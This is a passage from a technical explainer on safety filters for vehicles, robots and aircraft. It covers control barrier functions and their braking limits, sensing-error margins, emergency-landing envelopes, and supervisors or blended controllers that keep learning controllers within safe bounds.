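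Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulate a filter of this kind. Their object must stay at least 2 m from a wall, but its ordinary controller steers it towards a point behind the wall. With their settings, the filter does nothing until the object is 0.6 m from the 2 m boundary. At that distance, the planned and permitted speeds are both 1.8 m/s, so the command does not jump when the filter takes over, and the design needs hysteresis much less.

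### Choosing γ for real brakes

A vehicle can follow this speed limit only if its brakes are strong enough. If its speed is always γ × distance, it must brake at a rate of γ × speed. At 10 m/s and γ = 0.5, this requires braking of 5 m/s². If the brakes can provide only 4 m/s², γ can be at most 0.4, and the vehicle has to start slowing 25 m from the wall instead of 20 m.

The largest possible γ depends on the highest speed at which the vehicle approaches the wall. For brakes of 4 m/s², and leaving out any delay, the values are:

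| Highest speed | Largest γ | Slowing starts at | Distance needed with constant hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.8 per second | 6.25 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.4 per second | 25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.2 per second | 100 m | 50 m |

The vehicle always starts slowing at twice the distance it would need to stop under constant full braking. It brakes hardest at the start and then more and more gently, so it uses its full braking ability only for a moment.

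Slowing this early makes the approach take longer. With γ = 0.4, a vehicle that starts slowing from 10 m/s at 25 m takes about eight seconds to get within 1 m of the wall. A vehicle that braked hard at the last moment and stopped 1 m from the wall would cover the same distance in less than four. A γ chosen for 20 m/s lengthens the approach further at lower speeds, because the vehicle would have to begin slowing from 10 m/s at 50 m.

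Designers can replace γ × h with any function that increases with h and is zero at the limit. For example, capping speed at √(2 × 2 × distance) produces constant braking of 2 m/s². The vehicle then starts slowing at the distances in the table's third column, and the settings don't have to change with its speed.

### Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the designer chose γ = 0.4 for braking of 4 m/s², but a wet road reduces it to 3 m/s². At 25 m and 10 m/s, no available command obeys the rule, so the guarantee no longer holds. A filter that only searches for permitted commands will find none.

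If the filter falls back on the hardest available braking, the vehicle still avoids the wall, though it exceeds the permitted speed for 12.5 m, until it has slowed to 5 m/s. Even with brakes of 2 m/s², half of what the designer assumed, it would just stop at the wall. Braking early provides this reserve, which would also cover the half-second delay in the original wall example, where stopping takes 17.5 m in total with brakes of 4 m/s².

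The square-root rule has the same reserve if its designer assumes gentle braking, but none if the designer assumes the hardest possible braking. A proof that the vehicle stays safe does not show how large this reserve is, because the proof treats the model of the brakes as exact.

### When the command sets acceleration

A driver's pedals set acceleration, and the speed takes time to follow. The rule for speed then does not contain the command at all, so a filter cannot use it directly. Engineers solve this by applying the rule twice. They first define the spare speed, which is the permitted speed minus the actual one:

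spare speed = γ₁ × distance − speed

They then require that the spare speed not fall faster than γ₂ times its own value. For the wall, this gives

braking ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂) × speed − γ₁ × γ₂ × distance

With both values at 0.5, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s starts braking at 40 m instead of 20 m. It brakes very gently at first, and the braking peaks at about 1.8 m/s² two seconds later, when the wall is 22 m away.

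The guarantee applies only if the vehicle starts at or below the permitted speed. Moon and colleagues simulated an object starting at 25 m/s from several distances, again with a boundary 2 m from the wall. When it started 4 m from the wall, where the permitted speed was 9 m/s, it hit the wall. The braking set by the formula was about 120 m/s² at first, then less as the object slowed. The simulation put no limit on braking, so the object crashed because the formula set too little. A real vehicle could end up above the permitted speed when another car cuts in close ahead.

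### A second, catastrophic boundary

To handle these cases, Moon and colleagues distinguish a boundary that is dangerous to cross from one that is catastrophic to cross. In the wall example, the first is 2 m from the wall and the second is the wall itself. In a battery pack, one burning cell would be a danger, and a fire that spreads from cell to cell would be a catastrophe.

They rescale the slack to a value s that is 0 at the first boundary and −1 at the second, and require

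rate of change of s ≥ −γ × s ÷ (s + 1)

Near the first boundary this is almost the ordinary rule. Between the boundaries s is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the object has to move back. As s approaches −1, the divisor approaches zero and the required speed grows without limit. With the γ of 3 per second from the simulation, the two rules compare as follows:

| Distance from the wall | Speed away from the wall, ordinary rule | Speed away from the wall, two-boundary rule |
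|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 1 m | 3 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 4.5 m/s | 18 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 5.4 m/s | 54 m/s |

A version for acceleration commands works like a spring that stiffens as it compresses. Moon and colleagues prove that an object between the two boundaries never reaches the second, whatever its speed. In their simulations, the new controller prevented both collisions that occurred with the ordinary one.

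No real vehicle could brake hard enough to repeat this result. The peak braking was between 200 and 5,500 m/s², depending on the starting point and settings, while a car on a dry road manages about 9 m/s². Even at a constant rate, stopping from 25 m/s within 4 m would have required 78 m/s². The proof relies on unlimited braking, so a designer has to leave enough room between the boundaries for the brakes the vehicle has. A vehicle that can brake at 4 m/s² and crosses the first boundary at 4 m/s needs at least 2 m to stop.

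### More caution near people and costly objects

A lower γ makes a robot more cautious around every obstacle, but a robot in a building should keep its distance from people and can pass close to walls. *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (Bahati, Bena and colleagues, 2025) treats where the obstacles are and how much caution each deserves as separate questions.

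Their method first computes h from a map of the occupied space. It then computes a second quantity, a field of arrows that point away from the obstacles. The designer sets the length of the arrows on each surface, and the computer fills in the space between surfaces smoothly. The rule multiplies the robot's speed towards an obstacle by the length of the arrow, so longer arrows permit less speed:

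speed towards the obstacle ≤ γ × h ÷ length of the arrow

Suppose γ is 0.5, h is the distance, and the arrows have a length of 1 near a wall and 6 near a person. From 3 m away, the robot may approach the wall at 1.5 m/s but the person at only 0.25 m/s. The filter therefore starts to intervene much farther from the person than from the wall.

In one simulated example, an image-recognition network labelled each object, and Bahati and colleagues gave walls a priority of 1, chairs 3 and people 6. A formula then converted the priorities into arrow lengths. In other examples, surfaces with uncertain positions and fast-moving objects had longer arrows. The zone around a moving object also stretched in its direction of travel and grew while it accelerated.

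If the network mistakes a person for a chair, the robot approaches faster than it should, but the rule still prevents contact because h still reaches zero at the person's surface. The motor factory's robot, by contrast, relied on contact being gentle enough for the part of the body it might hit. The rule does not help if the map shows no obstacle where the person stands. The complete control loop was tested only in simulation, and hardware tests remain future work.

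### When the measured slack is wrong

The filter calculates the permitted speed from the measured h, not the true one. If a sensor always overstates the distance by 1 m, a vehicle with γ = 0.4 is still allowed to move at 0.4 m/s when it touches the wall. Overstating the distance by 10 percent is less of a problem, because the error shrinks as the vehicle gets closer. The vehicle behaves as if γ were 0.44, so it still never reaches the wall but needs slightly stronger brakes.

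The standard remedy is to demand that the rule hold for every position the robot might be in, given the largest possible sensing error. This adds a margin to the rule:

margin = largest error × how strongly the terms of the rule vary with position

Using the worst value of both factors everywhere makes the obstacles seem much larger than they are. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (Van Dolderen, 2025) varies the margin instead. The error allowance is small near several beacons, where the robot can estimate its position accurately, and larger in poorly covered areas. The robot takes the second factor from a grid calculated in advance, using only the cells it could reach in its next two steps.

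When the robot makes little progress close to an obstacle, a supervisor can also reduce the margin by ignoring the most extreme values in those cells, and it lowers the speed limit at the same time. The supervisor restores the larger margin, with some hysteresis, when the robot is moving well and has more room.

The simulated robot was 1 m square, with a diagonal of 1.41 m. Van Dolderen measured how much wider than this diagonal a passage had to be:

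| Margin | Extra width in a world with gaps | Extra width in a cluttered world |
|---|---|---|
| One worst-case margin everywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m |
| Error allowance varies with position | 0.45 m | 0.41 m |
| Full method | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |

The full method needed 65.2 percent less extra width in the first world and 68.5 percent less in the second. It was the only one of the three methods that reached its goal, and it caused no collisions. The figures are averages of three runs per world. Most of the improvement came from the varying error allowance, which alone reduced the extra width by 62 percent in the cluttered world.

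Part of the gain comes from weakening the guarantee. The worst-case proof holds only when the robot accounts for every extreme value, but the supervisor ignores some of them in narrow passages, where the slack is smallest. The lower speed there makes a collision less severe but does not restore the proof. The grid values also come from sampled points, so even the largest may be smaller than the true maximum.

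The allowance for sensing error has a similar weakness, since it is meant to cover only 99.7 percent of readings. The robot takes 50 readings a second, so if their errors were independent and the allowance covered exactly 99.7 percent, about one reading every seven seconds would exceed it. In the simulation the estimated noise was higher than the true noise, which made this rarer. A real sensor's errors may persist for longer or all point the same way.

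### Robots that freeze

A filter can keep a robot safe and still leave it stuck. In the test world with gaps, Van Dolderen raised the highest noise level from 0.10 to 0.15 and then 0.20 m. The extra width the robot needed rose from 0.34 to 0.51 and then 0.65 m, and at the two higher noise levels the robot stopped in front of a passage it could have driven through. Better margins therefore delay freezing but cannot prevent it when the sensors are poor.

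A robot with perfect sensors can freeze too. Suppose it drives straight at a round pillar that stands between it and its goal. The planned command has no sideways part, so the filter's smallest safe change is to slow the robot down, and the robot creeps closer to the pillar without going round it. The filter adjusts only the present command, so the route planner has to detect the lack of progress and find a way round.

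Van Dolderen's supervisor measures progress for this reason, but the measurement needs careful tuning. When the supervisor could change its margin at every control step, it switched 56 times on the way to the goal. Requiring at least two seconds between changes reduced this to 5 switches but lengthened the trip from 35.0 to 43.7 seconds.

### A budget for leaving normal operation

A ground robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft without engine power can't stop. Its pilot may have to fly somewhat too slowly or too fast for a few seconds to land at all. In *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) calculate the states from which an aircraft can land safely if it is allowed a limited amount of such flight.

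One method divides flight into three regions. In one example, airspeeds of 66 to 79 m/s are normal. Speeds of 61 to 66 m/s and 79 to 84 m/s are degraded, or tolerable for a short time. Speeds below 61 m/s or above 84 m/s are forbidden. Each second in the degraded region uses up part of a budget, and the further the speed is from normal, the faster the budget runs out. An earlier version of the method counted only the time spent in the degraded region.

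Suppose the budget is 5 points, and flying slightly too slowly uses 0.2 points per second while flying much too slowly uses 0.8. The pilot could fly slightly too slowly for 25 seconds or much too slowly for about 6. The permitted action therefore depends on what the aircraft has already done as well as its present state, whereas a barrier function sets the permitted speed from the present state alone.

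The computer works backwards from a safe touchdown, much as the developers of ACAS X worked backwards from the point where two aircraft are closest. The aircraft must touch down at normal speed, descending at no more than 0.91 m/s. The computer finds every combination of speed, descent angle and height from which the pilot can land this way within the budget, even with the worst possible wind or other disturbances.

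In the calculation, the aircraft could land safely from a height of 30 m only if it started in the degraded region, outside the normal speed range. A rule that treated every departure from normal speed as a failure would therefore have ruled out every safe landing from that height.

The designer must still decide how heavily to penalize degraded flight. Mballo and colleagues prove that raising the penalty can only shrink the set of states from which a landing is possible, and that small changes in the penalty do not change the set abruptly. A simple search can therefore find the lowest penalty that meets a given requirement. In their example, the requirement was that the set include at most 35 percent of the degraded region, and the greatest height for a safe landing was then 33.5 m.

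The 35 percent is the share of the degraded region that the set contains. How long a particular flight spends in that region depends on the budget, and the example's budget of 5 is generous. At the highest costs, it allows five seconds anywhere in the degraded region, while a descent from 30 m at 70 m/s and the steepest permitted angle takes about eight seconds.

The results come from a numerical model with only three quantities: speed, descent angle and height. The calculation becomes much slower with each added quantity, so a realistic aircraft model would require approximations. The method also assumes that the designer knows how much damage each second of degraded flight causes. This value should be higher for an aircraft with worn parts, but the example does not derive it from measurements of wear.

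### A supervisor for a learned controller

A simple backup can also take over from a controller trained by trial and error. Shahna and colleagues put such a supervisor on their 6,000 kg robot, whose route planner was trained on 30,000 simulated trips.

For each trip, the robot has to stay inside a circle centred halfway between its start and its goal. The supervisor checks its position 20 times a second and has four modes:

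| Mode | When it begins | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Normal operation | Follows the learned planner |
| Warning | At 85 percent of the circle's radius | Drives more slowly |
| Brake | 0.10 m inside the circle's edge, or when the position data are faulty | Slows to a stop at 0.10 m/s² |
| Safe return | After braking | Drives to a predefined safe place |

The supervisor treats the position data as faulty if the position jumps by more than 0.10 m, the heading jumps by more than 0.10 radians (about 6°), or the data stop for half a second. The supervisor is latched, meaning that once it has braked, it does not resume the original trip by itself, so even a brief fault in the data ends the mission.

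Shahna and colleagues tested the robot on real ground, once on asphalt and once on loose soil. In each test, they caused one fault in the position signal, and the robot braked and drove back to the safe place. There were no obstacles, and the planner's top speed was only 0.25 m/s. They say that handling these two faults does not establish a general guarantee.

The thresholds also leave little room for braking. A robot moving at 0.25 m/s and braking at 0.10 m/s² needs 0.31 m to stop, three times the 0.10 m left when the brake mode begins. A robot heading straight for the circle's edge must therefore slow to about 0.14 m/s in the warning mode to stop before crossing it. The published proof shows only that the robot cannot cross the last 0.10 m between one check and the next, since it moves about 1 cm in that time.

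The position estimate is a larger concern. According to its own cameras, the robot came within 3 to 4 cm of its goals, but when the researchers' group compared the camera system with a precise satellite-based reference, the typical error was 0.5 to 0.6 m. The robot could therefore be well outside the circle while the supervisor still showed it inside. This does not matter in an empty test area, but beside a trench the circle would have to be smaller by at least the position error.

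### Less exploration near the boundary

A controller that keeps learning while it works has to try slightly random actions to find better ones, and a random action near the boundary may cross it. If a supervisor abruptly replaces such actions, the controller learns little from them, because many different mistakes lead to the same replacement.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe a method called AutoSafe, which mixes two actions instead. One comes from the learning controller and the other from a trusted controller designed with a model of the machine:

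action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × trusted action

The weight w is 0 well inside the safe region and 1 at the boundary. In between it follows a curve whose sharpness, p, the system also learns:

w = (e^(p × (1 − m)) − 1) ÷ (e^p − 1)

Here m is the remaining margin, from 1 in the safe interior to 0 at the boundary. Two values of p give these weights:

| Remaining margin m | Weight w, p = 3 | Random variation left, p = 3 | Weight w, p = 6 |
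|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 82% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The same weight that moves the action towards the trusted controller's action also shrinks the random variation. The machine therefore explores freely in the interior but hardly at all near the boundary, where the trusted controller takes over completely.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks, each with five random starting points. They counted how often each method broke a safety limit during learning:

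| Task | AutoSafe | Abrupt switch to the trusted controller | Barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0 | 0 | 43.8 |
| Controlling blood glucose | 0 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Flying a four-rotor drone | 0 | 50.0 | 876.6 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 0 | 0.2 | 17,502 |

AutoSafe also scored far higher than abrupt switching on the drone task, averaging 741 against 17.5. Abrupt switching scored slightly higher on the glucose task, and the difference for the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between runs.

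The barrier filter would have had no violations with a correct model, exact measurements and strong enough actuators, so at least one of these conditions must have failed, or the filter acted too rarely between measurements. The violations therefore do not refute the mathematics of barrier functions, but they show how little protection a filter may give when its assumptions are wrong. AutoSafe also depends on a model, because engineers use one to design the trusted controller and calculate the margin. A poor model could make the controller unsafe or the safe region unnecessarily small.

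The safety guarantee comes from the trusted controller taking over completely, which must happen while it can still recover. Mixing the two controllers' actions earlier, between the interior and the boundary, makes that takeover rarer and gentler. The mixture has no proof of safety, since an equal mix of a safe action and an unsafe one may still be unsafe.

Cao and colleagues also tested AutoSafe on a real cart balancing a pole. A small onboard computer controlled the cart 50 times a second while a separate workstation updated the learned controller. In three runs, the controller improved while operating safely, and the weight of the trusted controller fell over time. A cart-pole is a simple machine with an accurate model, so this test is weak evidence of how AutoSafe would perform on a drone in wind or a robot among people.

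A controller can also become unsafe because its surroundings change faster than it can learn. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how much the traffic around a car will change and compares this with the largest changes from which the controller recovered in training. If the forecast change is larger, the system lowers the risk it accepts and replaces any action that exceeds the new limit. In a simulated motorway merge with frequently changing traffic, this mainly reduced violations shortly after a change. The caution zone widens before the car has lost any distance, but only if the system forecasts the change in time.
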